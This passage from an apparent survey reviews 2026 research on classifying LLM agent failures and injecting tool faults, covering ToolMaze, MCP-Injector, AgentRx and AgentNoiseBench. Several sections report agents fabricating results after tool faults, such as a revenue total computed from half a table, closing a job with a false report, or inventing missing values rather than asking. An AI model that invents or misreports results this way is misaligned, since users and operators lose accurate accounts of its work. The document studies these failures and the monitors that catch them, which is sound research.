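Sun and colleagues wanted to separate bad planning from bad execution. In 1,109 of their 4,209 test cases, the model must write a complete plan before doing anything. In another 900, it is given a partly finished run, including the tools' outputs, and chooses the next one to three actions. A further 1,500 cases add between two and ten irrelevant tools, 300 contain a broken tool, and 400 are impossible. A judge model decides whether each answer is correct, grades it and assigns the error labels. A plan that differs from the reference solution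 still counts as correct if it would work.

These are the results for five of the 12 models, with the most common error in each setting:

| Model | Complete plan correct | Most common error | Next actions correct | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | E3, in 16.4% | 77.4% | E4, in 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | E3, in 16.7% | 80.1% | E4, in 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | E3, in 24.4% | 77.3% | E4, in 16.2% |
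| GPT-4o | 19.5% | E3, in 43.7% | 57.6% | E4, in 31.3% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 8.4% | E3, in 49.7% | 38.8% | E4, in 44.3% |

When writing complete plans, 11 of the 12 models, all from 2025 or earlier, broke constraints more often than they made any other error. When choosing the next actions, all 12 made mostly logic errors. A likely reason is that a long plan has to satisfy every condition at once, while the next action usually depends on only a few. The two settings use different tasks, but Sun and colleagues found a similar gap in difficulty when they tested both settings on the same 300 cases.

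The weaker models also made more errors per plan. Assuming only incorrect plans received error labels, GPT-5 averaged about 1.3 labels per incorrect plan and InternVL3.5-30B about 2.1.

The models refused impossible tasks more often when the constraints conflicted than when information was missing. GPT-5 refused 80% of the first kind and 40% of the second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 72% and 19%.

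Sun and colleagues also tested whether the categories help to repair plans. A critic reviewed plans from six models, and the models then revised them. All six scored higher when the critic used the error categories than when it didn't, by 6 to 22 percentage points. These gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because the judge marks plans by the same categories, so the critic's feedback in effect told the models how their plans would be marked.

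Executing the revised plans is a fairer test. On 200 tasks from τ²-bench, APB's feedback raised the share of GPT-4o's plans that the judge considered correct from 35.0% to 65.5%, but the average reward for executing them rose only from 0.56 to 0.63. The two scales differ, but most of the improvement in the judge's ratings evidently didn't carry over to execution. The diagnosis is still useful, since execution also improved for two other models.

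### Which error should get the label?

If each failed run gets only one label, annotators have to choose which of the run's errors to mark. In one run from Who&When, a 2025 dataset of failed multi-agent runs, a browsing agent couldn't open a document at step 3, and the dataset marks that step as the failure. Barke and colleagues point out that the orchestrator recovered by passing the job to a file-reading agent. That agent saved the document in one place and then, at step 33, tried to read it from another place that didn't exist. They label step 33 because the run never recovered from that mistake.

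This is a sensible choice for a developer who wants to know where a run failed. But fixing the browsing agent would probably also have saved the run, because the file-reading agent would then have been unnecessary. The critical step may not be the only place for a repair, or the best one.

"Unrecoverable" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent could not recover or only that it did not. In the delivery example, the truck could still have returned to Paris after reaching London, so no failure was strictly unrecoverable until the agent closed the job with a false report. In practice, Barke and colleagues look for the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover, which here is step 3.

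Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTracer*, work backward to the critical step. They study agents that write software. Their annotators start from the failing test, find the step that produced the error, and keep tracing causes back until they reach the earliest wrong decision. In the delivery example, there was no parcel in London because the truck was empty, the truck was empty because it had left Paris without loading, and it had left because the agent misread "queued".

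Such a chain is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and a tester can check it by rerunning the agent from the chosen step. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a system that feeds the recorded model and tool outputs back to the agents up to that step, adds a repair instruction, and lets them continue live. They applied it to 536 failed web tasks. When a judge model chose a suspicious step and its diagnosis shaped the instruction, 20.1% of the failures became successes. Intervening at a random step without a diagnosis repaired 3.7%, and intervening at the last step repaired 1.3%. This suggests that a diagnosis helps, although the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing the right step from that of giving the right instruction.

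Luan and colleagues sort failures into four categories, which they describe as symptoms rather than causes: the agent breaks a task constraint, repeats itself without progress, continues despite an unresolved problem, or acts inconsistently with its plan or the plan's results. Symptoms are easier to observe than causes, but they may appear long after the original error. In one Magentic-One run, the orchestrator wrongly treated a file as downloaded. A content filter later blocked a request at step 51, and Barke and colleagues' automated system attributed the failure to this more conspicuous event.

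Giving a run several labels avoids an arbitrary choice, but the labels can then fail to distinguish one run from another. Luan and colleagues' runs average 2.8 of the four symptoms. Inconsistent action appears in 87% of the runs and a broken constraint in 82%, so a developer would learn little from either label. The annotators therefore also name one primary category.

### The agent or the software around it

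When a run fails because a server was down, improving the model won't help much. The AgentRx categories for system failures, access blocks and missing tools mostly cover such cases. Across all four sets of runs, they account for 24 of the 169 labels, or 14%. Misread tool outputs are the largest category, with 52, followed by failures to follow instructions or the plan, with 41. An invalid tool call is the critical step only once. Tools usually reject such calls with an error message, so the agent can try again.

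The category names can mislead. Under the checklist, a failure counts as "under-specified user intent" when the agent goes ahead without the missing information or doesn't ask for it, although the name suggests the user is at fault. This is the most common category in τ-bench, with 13 of 39 failures, and a better agent would have avoided many of them by asking.

TRAIL's annotators disagreed about whether to attribute errors in tool calls to the agent or to the tool. In one run that Madvil and colleagues examined, an agent repeatedly sent malformed arguments to a page-scrolling tool. The annotations sometimes attribute the error to the model that wrote the arguments and sometimes to the tool that rejected them, so a count of errors by component would split a single fault between the two.

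Before labelling, Li and colleagues dropped a third of their 7,936 recorded runs: 1,425 that timed out, 402 with incomplete records and 825 with a broken test environment. Nobody can label a truncated record properly, but removing the timeouts may have biased the results. One of their error types is unproductive looping, and an agent stuck in a loop is especially likely to run out of time.

### How well do annotators agree?

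Barke and colleagues had three people label the same 30 runs. The kappas for the three pairs of labelers were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.90, which is near-perfect agreement by the usual convention. Their average is 0.90, though the paper gives 0.89. But all 30 runs came from the three systems used to develop the categories. The sample is also small enough that changing one label would move kappa by about 0.04.

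Li and colleagues measured agreement on the critical step instead of the category. Two annotators independently labelled 15% of the runs, and their kappa was 0.73.

Luan and colleagues report lower agreement from three annotators who labelled all 536 failures:

| What the annotators decided | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Primary category | 0.62 |
| Complete set of categories | 0.57 |
| Broken constraint present | 0.70 |
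| Repetition without progress present | 0.37 |
| Unresolved problem present | 0.72 |
| Inconsistent action present | 0.69 |

Repetition was the hardest category to agree on, probably because trying again is often reasonable. Luan and colleagues count a repeated action only after the trajectory has shown that the current plan can't succeed. They don't count a single justified retry or a retry that uses new information.

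The kappa of 0.62 for the primary category is doubtful. Luan and colleagues also report that pairs of annotators agreed on the category 89.9% of the time. Both figures can be right only if chance agreement was about 73%, which would require roughly 85% of the labels to fall into one category. The largest category in the final annotations has 38%. If the annotators' own labels were spread similarly, 89.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.86.

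Other figures from the same study do show substantial disagreement among the three annotators. They gave the same complete answer (all the categories, the primary category and the step) in only 39% of cases. A fourth annotator then reviewed all 536 cases and, in 100 of them, settled on an answer that none of the three had given.

Unclear definitions can cause even careful annotators to disagree. TRAIL defines "goal deviation" as deviating from the task or a subtask, and "instruction non-compliance" as doing something other than the task provided. Madvil and colleagues found that one event, in which a model answered from memory when it should have used a search agent, had both labels. Its impact was rated high under one label and medium under the other. Madvil and colleagues had an interest in finding faults in the benchmark because they work for Deepchecks, which was testing its own evaluation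 software on TRAIL. However, the quoted definitions do overlap.

A failure label describes only one run, even if the label is perfectly reliable. Luan and colleagues reran the failed tasks from the beginning with the model's temperature at zero. The same failure recurred in 68% of the attempts, and in all three attempts for only 41% of the tasks. These figures are approximate because the researchers used a judge model to determine whether two failures were the same. Still, a developer who labels one failed run per task may get a rather different ranking of problems when the tasks are run again.

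### Finding the critical step automatically

Reading a single run takes a person more than 20 minutes, so people can't read every failure of an agent with many users. Barke and colleagues automated the diagnosis. A language model turns the tool descriptions, the company's policy and the trajectory into a list of checks, each with a condition for when it applies. For example, when an agent tells a customer that a shop has 11 T-shirt options, a check recounts them from the tool's reply. A judge model then uses the trajectory and the list of violations to identify the critical step and its category.

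With GPT-5 as the model, and taking the best of several configurations for each set of runs, the diagnoses matched the human labels this often:

| Runs | Step, judge alone | Step, AgentRx | Category, judge alone | Category, AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 29.9% | 42.7% | 30.8% | 47.0% |
| Flash | 80.2% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 65.9% |
| Magentic-One | 32.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 46.2% |
| Nine other domains | 51.9% | 61.5% | 46.7% | 59.3% |

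The high scores on Flash are less impressive because a typical Flash run has only three steps. On the longer runs, the system gets the exact step wrong more than half the time. Choosing the best configuration after seeing the results also favours AgentRx a little.

The judge makes more mistakes in some categories than in others, so its category counts can mislead. In a breakdown of the τ-bench results, missing information from the user was the most common cause of failure, but the judge never identified it correctly. A developer who relied on the automated counts would have missed the agent's main problem.

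Dividing the work into smaller pieces seems to help. When GPT-5.4 read whole trajectories at once in Madvil and colleagues' tests on TRAIL, human annotators had marked only 29% of the places it marked as errors in general-assistant tasks, and 7% in longer software tasks. The figures rose to 82% and 86% when their framework had the same model judge each step separately. This measure doesn't count missed errors, so a system can score higher by marking only the errors it is surest of. Li and colleagues use the F1 score, which also counts missed errors. Their tool scored between 46% and 48%, compared with 16% to 19% for a model that read the raw logs.

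### Categories that recur

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) collects more than 60 named failure categories from 27 papers and merges them into six clusters: tool calls, planning under constraints, long tasks, coordination between agents, safety, and faulty measurement, which is a problem with benchmarks rather than agents.

The number of papers in a cluster reflects what researchers chose to study, not how often agents fail that way. Findings that recur across studies with different methods are more informative. One of the papers in the synthesis found that models tend to make up missing values instead of asking for them, which agrees with APB's low refusal rates for missing information and with the most common τ-bench failure in AgentRx. The synthesis, MAST and CodeTracer all report agents that lose sight of their goal and repeat themselves. Agents often break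 constraints in APB, and the synthesis cites a travel-planning benchmark on which GPT-4 produced an acceptable complete plan only 0.6% of the time, although it met individual constraints far more often.

Albayaydh and colleagues take such overlap as evidence that their clusters are sound. It is some evidence, but the schemes aren't all independent. Luan and colleagues, for instance, derived their four categories from MAST.

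### What ordinary failures leave out

A taxonomy can only include failures that occurred in the runs its makers read. In the false loading report, for example, the tool returns "loaded" while the parcel stays on the dock. If the agent believes the report and drives to London, none of the nine AgentRx categories clearly applies. The agent reads the output correctly, invents nothing and makes a valid tool call. Under the checklist, a system failure requires an explicit error signal such as a timeout, and there is none. Unless the company's procedure requires a cargo check, the annotator is left with "inconclusive", a tenth option meant to be used sparingly.

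Testers who deliberately cause such faults have added labels for them. Sun and colleagues sort responses to broken tools by what the agent did next, rather than by E1 to E6. Xu and colleagues label whether the agent was aware of the perturbation.

Perturbation can also change how common the existing categories are. GPT-5 misunderstood tools in 2.3% of APB's complete plans and 8.2% of its next-action cases, but in 15.8% of the cases with irrelevant tools added. These percentages come from different sets of cases, so part of the difference may come from the tasks. To attribute a failure category to a perturbation, a tester has to label the failures of the unperturbed runs too, preferably without knowing which runs were perturbed.

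Most of these schemes also ignore runs that passed. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked an agent's runs in τ²-bench's shop against five rules for tool use and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. Luan and colleagues describe a system that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, but the pages it opened didn't contain the data. Two of the repaired versions reported that the data was missing and failed, while a plain rerun guessed 30% from general knowledge and passed.

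## Making tools fail while the agent works, 2026

In fault injection, the tester makes a tool fail on purpose during a run and watches what the agent does next, rather than waiting for one to fail in an ordinary run. Injecting the fault between the agent and its tools is convenient because neither has to be changed.

MCP-Injector, the program that Iannillo and colleagues wrote for their experiment, handles every call in four stages. It reads the tool's name and arguments, determines whether to interfere, passes the call on or tampers with it, and logs what it did. It can fake an error message or a hang without contacting the real tool. To corrupt a reply, it lets the tool run and then changes the text before it reaches the agent. The tool's action has still taken effect, so the parcel for London is on the truck even if the agent reads otherwise.

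The log is necessary because a planned fault doesn't always reach the agent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) planned a fault for each of 2,100 runs in which agents worked with real files and databases. In 118 of those runs, the agent never made the call the fault was planned for. In another 84, the fault was meant to degrade the reply but couldn't, for example because the reply was a single row.

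Testers also differ in how they pick the calls to disturb. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), every eligible step has the same chance of a fault. If that chance is 10%, the probability of at least one fault is 27% in a run with three eligible steps and 65% in a run with ten, so long tasks look more fragile simply because they have more steps. Kaynar and colleagues avoid this by choosing one call per task in advance.

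### What the agent should do about a fault

Besides being explicit (with an error message) or silent, faults differ in persistence. A transient fault has gone by the next call or soon after, a permanent one stays until somebody repairs the tool, and an intermittent one comes and goes in bursts. The right response depends on both properties:

| | Transient | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Try again | Use another tool or route; if there is none, stop and report |
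| Silent | Notice the error, then ask again | Notice the error, then use another route or stop and report |

An agent should be more careful with an intermittent fault, because one good reply doesn't show that the tool is working again. It should keep checking the tool's results and switch to another tool if the fault returns.

The agent can't see how long a fault will last, but the error message may contain a clue. "Service Temporarily Unavailable" suggests that a retry could work, while "Tool Permanently Removed" suggests that it won't. Without a clue, a sensible agent retries once or twice and then tries another approach. Even a retry can do harm if the tool acts on the world. For example, if the loading tool put a parcel on the truck but the confirmation got lost, a second call might load another parcel, so the agent should check the truck before retrying.

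An agent can notice a silent fault only if it has some evidence of it. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agent had different information. In one run, a later lookup might show the parcel still on the dock in Paris, while in the other nothing the agent read contradicted the word "loaded". Only the agent that ignored the lookup clearly made a mistake, though the other might have been wise to check.

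### ToolMaze

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark for which they know every way around a broken tool in advance. Its 270 simulated tools are modelled on real services, such as weather lookup, translation and flight booking. The tools return answers from fixed tables, which makes the runs easy to reproduce.

Each task starts as a dependency graph. A language model picks some tools and links them wherever one tool's output supplies another's input. Zhu and colleagues had already grouped the tools, or short chains of tools, that do the same job, so a program can list every valid sequence of calls, including detours through equivalent tools. A language model then turns the graph into a request, for example from someone who is considering investing in Apple and wants the share price in euros. Another model tries to reconstruct the graph from the request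 alone, and Zhu and colleagues kept the task only if that model succeeded.

The 400 tasks come in four levels of 100:

| Level | Structure | Average calls | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | One chain with no substitutes | 5.3 | 1 |
| C2 | A step with a direct substitute | 5.8 | 2 |
| C3 | A group of steps that another group can replace | 6.7 | 2 |
| C4 | Several such choices in one task | 11.0 | 6 |

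A delivery with a single road to London would be at C1.

Every task runs once without faults and once with each of four types of fault (explicit or silent, and either transient or permanent), which makes 2,000 cases. Where tools are interchangeable, the fault affects whichever one the agent tries first, so the agent can't avoid it by luck. The other tools keep working.

A language model wrote the silent faults in nine styles. A tool might return Tokyo's weather when asked for Beijing's, report ten items but return an empty list, or confirm a booking without a booking number. Zhu and colleagues required each fault to be detectable by common sense or basic logic, without checking anything elsewhere. The false loading report would break this rule, because "loaded" is a sensible reply and only a look inside the truck would show that it was false. ToolMaze's silent faults are therefore relatively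 easy to detect.

### Success, recovery and cost

Zhu and colleagues report three measures. The success rate is the share of runs that complete the task or, if no route remains, stop and report the problem. The recovery rate covers only the runs that met the fault. It is the share in which the agent responded correctly to it, even if the task later failed for another reason. The recovery cost of a run that met the fault is

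1 − *s* × *c*\* / max(*c*, *c*\*)

where *c* is the number of calls the agent made from the fault onwards, *c*\* is the smallest number that would have been enough, and *s* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the loading tool fails once and the shortest way to finish from there takes four calls. An agent that needs five has a cost of 0.2, and an agent that fails has a cost of 1 however few calls it makes.

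These are the success rates of two of the nine models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a warning that tools may fail:

| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | With warning | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 34.8% | 46.8% |
| Silent, transient | 5.8% | 27.8% | 12.0% | 25.5% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.8% | 19.8% |

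Without faults, Claude completed 77.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek 69.8%. Under silent faults, Claude completed about 6%, whether or not a second call would have worked. We would expect this if Claude rarely noticed the faults, because it would then rarely have a reason to retry.

When faults were explicit and permanent, having a substitute tool made a large difference. With the ordinary prompt, Claude succeeded in 6% of the C1 tasks, where it had to stop and report, and in 55% of the C2 tasks, where it could use another tool. Its success rate fell to 23% at C3 and 24% at C4.

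The average recovery cost is less trustworthy, because a run that never reaches the fault is scored as zero. Under silent permanent faults, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had an average recovery cost of 0.68 and Claude 0.92, although Qwen completed even fewer tasks. About three in ten of Qwen's runs must have ended before reaching the fault. Recovery cost makes up a third of the combined score that Zhu and colleagues use to rank the models. With the ordinary prompt, Qwen ranks ahead of Claude on this score, 31.6 to 27.4, although it completed 22% of all tasks and Claude completed 33%.

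### What the warning did

The warning helped Claude most with explicit transient faults, where it recovered nearly all of the loss. With silent faults, it recovered less than a third.

However, besides warning the agent, the second prompt asked it to consider whether each reply was coherent, mentioned that other combinations of tools might work, and instructed it to stop and report if nothing did. The ordinary prompt had no instruction to stop and required the agent to complete every part of the task. An agent that followed it might well keep going after a permanent failure, which ToolMaze counts as wrong.

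This probably explains one of the largest gains. When a tool on a C1 task failed permanently with an error message, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 9% of runs with the ordinary prompt and 60% with the other. The fault was already obvious, so the other prompt helped mainly by telling the agent to stop. Gemini's gain on silent transient faults, from 7% to 43%, is better evidence of greater vigilance, because there the agent only had to notice the bad reply and ask again.

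A warned agent might also become too suspicious and abandon tasks that were going well. The paper gives a second set of scores for tasks without faults, which are close to the first (76.3% for Claude). But it describes the warning as applying only to tasks with faults, so these scores may not measure false alarms.

### A fault mix from bug reports

Zhu and colleagues gave each of their four combinations equal weight. Iannillo and colleagues wanted a mix closer to real failures. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tool servers and had GPT-4o classify 57,240 threads by failure type and persistence. About a quarter of the threads described a failure.

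Six operators in MCP-Injector reproduce the types they found:

| Fault | What happens to the reply | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message replaces it | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | About a third of the words change to random values | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | It never arrives | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | Data changes type, for example from text to a number | 4.0% |
| Delay | It arrives 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
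| Minor mistake | One character changes in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

Permanent faults make up 91.3% of the mix, intermittent ones 8.0% and transient ones less than 1%. These shares describe the faults people report, which can be very different from the faults that occur. A user whose call times out and then works on the second attempt has little reason to open an issue, and developers can't easily investigate a fault they can't reproduce. Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge this bias and call their mix a stress profile. They also compare it with a study of 520 software faults in NASA missions, in which a much smaller majority, 61.4%, were reliably reproducible.

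The experiment ran 25 tasks with two models (gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b), three harnesses and three conditions, repeating each combination three times for a total of 1,350 runs. In one control condition the agent used its tools directly, and in the other it used them through MCP-Injector, which passed every call unchanged. Scores were similar in both, so MCP-Injector itself did little or no harm to performance.

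Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet 420 of the 450 runs completed, meaning the agent gave some answer before an error or limit could end the run. An operator who monitored only crashes and timeouts would have thought the system was fairly healthy.

Much of the fall is due to how the faults work. MCP-Injector draws a fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affects every later call to every tool. Going by the published weights, all the tools should return errors throughout about two thirds of the runs. In those runs, retrying or switching tools can't work, so the agent can only answer from memory or report the problem. This is realistic for a server outage, since each task used the tools of a single server, but too harsh for a bug that affects only one tool.

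The experiment also contains almost no information about temporary faults. Of the 1,905 faults that fired, nine were transient or intermittent.

### Six ways a run can end

Iannillo and colleagues sorted the 450 runs with faults switched on into six categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Unaffected | A search for icons scored 10 because the fault didn't touch the calls it needed |
| Partial degradation | An answer on the nutritional content of fruit mixed some real data with half-remembered facts and scored 1.9 |
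| Graceful degradation | An agent explained that it couldn't query a map tool and offered to try another approach |
| Catastrophic completion | An agent apologised that it couldn't run the I Ching tools and delivered nothing useful |
| Tool bypass | An agent converted units from memory and never called a tool |
| Non-completion | An agent kept retrying a car-price tool that denied it access until it ran out of turns |

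Partial degradation was the most common category, at 56% of runs. Tool bypass accounted for 6%, but about as many runs fell into that category when there were no faults.

The boundaries between the categories are not always clear. The map agent and the I Ching agent both reported that they couldn't do the job, and scored 0 on every measure. One run of a museum task appears as an example of both non-completion and catastrophic completion. In one of the "unaffected" runs, the agent had lost its events tool and listed conferences from memory, but the judge model still gave it 9.8 for tool use.

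Iannillo and colleagues examined reasoning from one of the harnesses, in which the agents never recognized that a fault was permanent. They usually guessed that they had got a parameter wrong and tried a small variation or a different tool. After 57% of faults the agent called a different tool next, after 21% it called the same tool again, and after 22% it stopped calling tools and answered. The agents retried at most twelve times in a row.

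The map agent's score of 0 is a problem for anyone using these results to choose an agent, because an honest report scores no higher than a bare refusal and lower than a plausible made-up answer.

### Honest failures and invented answers

Kaynar and colleagues use a better scoring method, which classes each final answer as correct, fabricated or an honest failure. A fabricated answer is any wrong or unsupported result that the agent presents as fact. Two judge models agreed on these outcomes with a kappa of 0.91, compared with 0.58 when they sorted a sample of runs into behavioural categories such as retry loops and drift.

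Four agents worked on 30 tasks with nine types of fault. Three of the types show the range:

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or degraded data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. An agent that can't open a file has no partial total to report, and usually admits it has no answer. Still, the type of fault explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an agent fabricated, and the choice of model about 4%.

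Kaynar and colleagues also found that agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs when they retried a visibly failing call at most once, and in 7.0% when they retried it three times or more. Runs with incomplete data have no visible failure to retry, so they all fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication.

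They then added a monitor to catch invented answers. A stronger model reviews the run as it happens and sends corrections, and a program compares the final answer with what the tools returned. The share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But the program recomputes totals from the rows the agent received, so the $32,000 figure would apparently pass unless a separate check detected the missing rows.

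### Five hazards with a way out

A fault that makes the task impossible can't reveal whether an agent is good at recovering. Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, therefore left at least one way to reach the right answer in all 1,106 tasks of their benchmark, ToolBench-X. They injected five kinds of hazard and tested 12 models:

| Hazard | Example from the delivery | Average accuracy |
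|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | The documentation gives weights in kilograms, but the tool now uses pounds | 42% |
| Invocation error | The software drops the dock number from a correct call | 26% |
| Execution failure | The loading tool times out | 33% |
| Output drift | The dock number arrives inside an extra layer of formatting | 58% |
| Cross-source conflict | The depot and the carrier disagree about where the parcel is | 32% |

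The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% of all tasks. Different hazards occur in different tasks, so comparing the averages doesn't isolate the effect of each hazard.

Tian and colleagues also tested five models with working tools on a sample of 200 tasks. The models' accuracy was roughly 35 to 50 percentage points higher than with the hazards, so the hazards caused much of the difficulty.

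They then had the models retry the tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 53.5% with the extra rounds and 77.5% with the description.

Tian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is diagnosis and that agents can often recover once they know which hazard they face. The experiment supports this, but describing the hazard can also reveal much of the solution. For example, an agent told that a weight is in pounds only needs to convert it. In practice, it may be that nobody knows the agent has failed, let alone why.

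After the first failed call, the models tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases. Models that retried more often weren't consistently more accurate. This may be because retrying can help after a timeout but not when a field has been renamed.

### Why one test finds robust agents and another finds collapse

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents kept 97% of their accuracy on average when tools failed. These results look hard to reconcile with a fall from 77% to 6%, but the tests differed in almost everything that matters:

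| | Rabanser and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | Errors and timeouts in about 2% of calls | An error or an implausible reply at a chosen step | Mostly errors | Five hazards |
| Persistence | The next call usually works | One call or the rest of the run | Nearly always the rest of the run | Varies, but recovery is possible |
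| Alternatives | Other calls still work | None at C1, at least one at C2 to C4 | Usually none, because all tools fail | At least one route to the answer |
| Score | Share of normal accuracy kept, capped at 1 | Task completed, or stopped if no route remains | A judge's rating out of 10 | Correct final answer |

Faults were so rare that high Princeton scores were nearly guaranteed. About four in five runs of ten calls contain no fault, so an agent that failed whenever it met one would still keep about 81% of its accuracy. The lowest of the 15 scores was 0.81, though the match may be a coincidence because runs vary in length.

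ToolMaze gives a cleaner comparison because the same model does the same tasks under different faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 97% of its normal success rate with an explicit transient fault, the closest match to the Princeton test, and 14% with a silent permanent fault. Changing only the fault can thus reproduce both the near-perfect score and the collapse.

Much of the fall that Iannillo and colleagues measured occurred because the faults persisted and the agents had no alternatives. Most of their agents had no working tools, and an honest report of this could score 0, so the fall mainly measures how badly a task goes without tools. The collapse under ToolMaze's silent transient faults is more worrying, because one more call would have returned the correct data and a careful reader would have seen that something was wrong.

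Gupta found that tool faults hurt agents more than rewording did, while Rabanser and colleagues found the opposite. The much higher rate of tool faults in Gupta's tests also helps explain this difference.

*AgentCheck* (2026) supports the distinction between broken tools and bad data. Its five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed to execute properly, but only about half of those in which the data was poor.

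But a developer can't assume that an agent will retry just because a tool has reported an error. In ToolMaze, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more than a third of its normal success rate when a tool failed once with an explicit error, and recovered nearly all of it with the second prompt. In ToolBench-X, the 12 models averaged only 33% on tasks with execution failures, which include plain timeouts, although some of those tasks may have been hard even with working tools.

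## Corrupting what the agent reads and changing its world, 2026

An agent can also go wrong even when all its tools work. Customers contradict themselves, written procedures go out of date, and a road can close while a truck is on its way. In 2026, testers began adding all three kinds of problem to their tests.

### Noise from users and tools

In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied logs of people using agents and identified common and damaging kinds of noise. Users give ambiguous or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant information, drift off topic, or test the limits of what the agent knows. Tools fail, or return replies that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded with irrelevant content.

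A language model adds the noise to a user's message or a tool's reply. Wang and colleagues tuned its prompt against a strong reference agent, giving OpenAI's o3 as their example. They looked for the prompt θ that

maximises *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; θ)), subject to the task remaining solvable

Here *x* is the original message or reply, *G*(*x*; θ) is the noisy version, and *L* is the performance that the reference agent *A* loses because of the noise. They then kept the prompt fixed and used it to test every model.

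This method resembles adaptive stress testing without the term that penalises improbable disturbances. The kinds of noise come from real logs, but the search makes each instance as harmful as it can. The results therefore show how agents cope with unusually bad cases of familiar noise, and probably overstate how much performance drops in ordinary use.

The tests covered 24 models, some with reasoning both on and off. The tasks came from τ²-bench, VitaBench (food delivery, shops and travel) and question sets that require searching. On average, noise lowered scores by 20.8% relative to clean runs.

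Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They argue that a model can often guess what a muddled customer meant, but can't guess what a missing tool reply contained. On τ²-bench, tool noise caused an average loss of about 34%, and user noise about 11%. On VitaBench the average losses were closer, at 23% and 19%, and tool noise did no more harm than user noise in 11 of the 25 model settings.

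Noise in the middle of a run usually did more damage than noise near the start or end. One possible reason is that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left at the end, while in the middle they treat noise as reliable information.

The results for individual kinds of noise are less trustworthy. In the retail tasks, ambiguity lowered the scores of all 17 models more than contradictory instructions did, although Wang and colleagues describe contradiction as the most damaging user noise and ambiguity as fairly mild. In the airline tasks, the scores with boundary-probing customers match the clean scores to the decimal for all 16 models, which looks like a copying error. In the delivery tasks, o3's score rose from 39 to 56 when users added irrelevant information.

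### Corrupting four sources

Procedures, earlier conversations and tool descriptions can mislead an agent too. Xu and colleagues perturbed these as well as the user's request. In the delivery from Paris to London, their twelve families of perturbation might look like this:

| Source | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No mention of London | A long story about past deliveries | The depot's name is misspelt |
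| Procedures | No cargo check | An unrelated guide to ferry bookings | The wrong name for the loading tool |
| Earlier conversation | No message giving the dock number | A settled discussion about another parcel | The wrong format for the parcel's number |
| Tool description | No lookup tool | Several invented tools that resemble the loading tool | A claim that the loading tool accepts only letters |

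A language model writes each edit in the voice of the original author, such as a hurried customer or an engineer revising notes, and must avoid words like "fake" that would reveal the perturbation. A separate model then checks that only the chosen source has changed, the goal and the correct answer are the same, at least one way to succeed remains, and the task still runs. An edit that fails any check goes back to be rewritten.

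The "incorrect" edits are often milder than the name suggests. The instructions to the model that writes them allow misspellings and wrong tool names but not changed numbers or dates, because those could change the answer. Some edits are still seriously misleading. In one legal task, the corrupted conversation directed the agent to an internal policy note instead of past filings, and the agent reached the wrong conclusion.

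APEX-Agents, one of the two benchmarks, also had no earlier conversations to corrupt, so the model generated one and then perturbed it. Unless the clean runs included the same conversation, part of the measured effect may come from the extra text.

### Letting the agent ask

If a request to send a parcel to London no longer names the city, and the scoring only checks for a parcel there, an agent that asks where to send it will fail if nobody answers, while one that guesses London will pass. Xu and colleagues therefore require the agent to ask the simulated user for missing information.

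That requirement can be too strict. In the acquisition task, the agent had to work out how much value the purchase would add:

(*X* − *Y*) × *Z* = (17.1 − 4.5) × 466 = 5,871.6 million dollars

*X* is the buyer's trading multiple (the ratio of its value to its earnings), *Y* is the multiple it pays, and *Z* is the target's earnings. The perturbation removed *X* from the conversation, but the figure, 17.1, still appeared twice in a slide deck that the agent could open. The agent neither asked for *X* nor looked for it. Instead, it multiplied *Y* (4.5) by *Z* (466) and reported the purchase price, 2,097.0. Finding *X* in the deck would have been as good as asking for it, so a fair rule should accept either.

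### Losses and weak points

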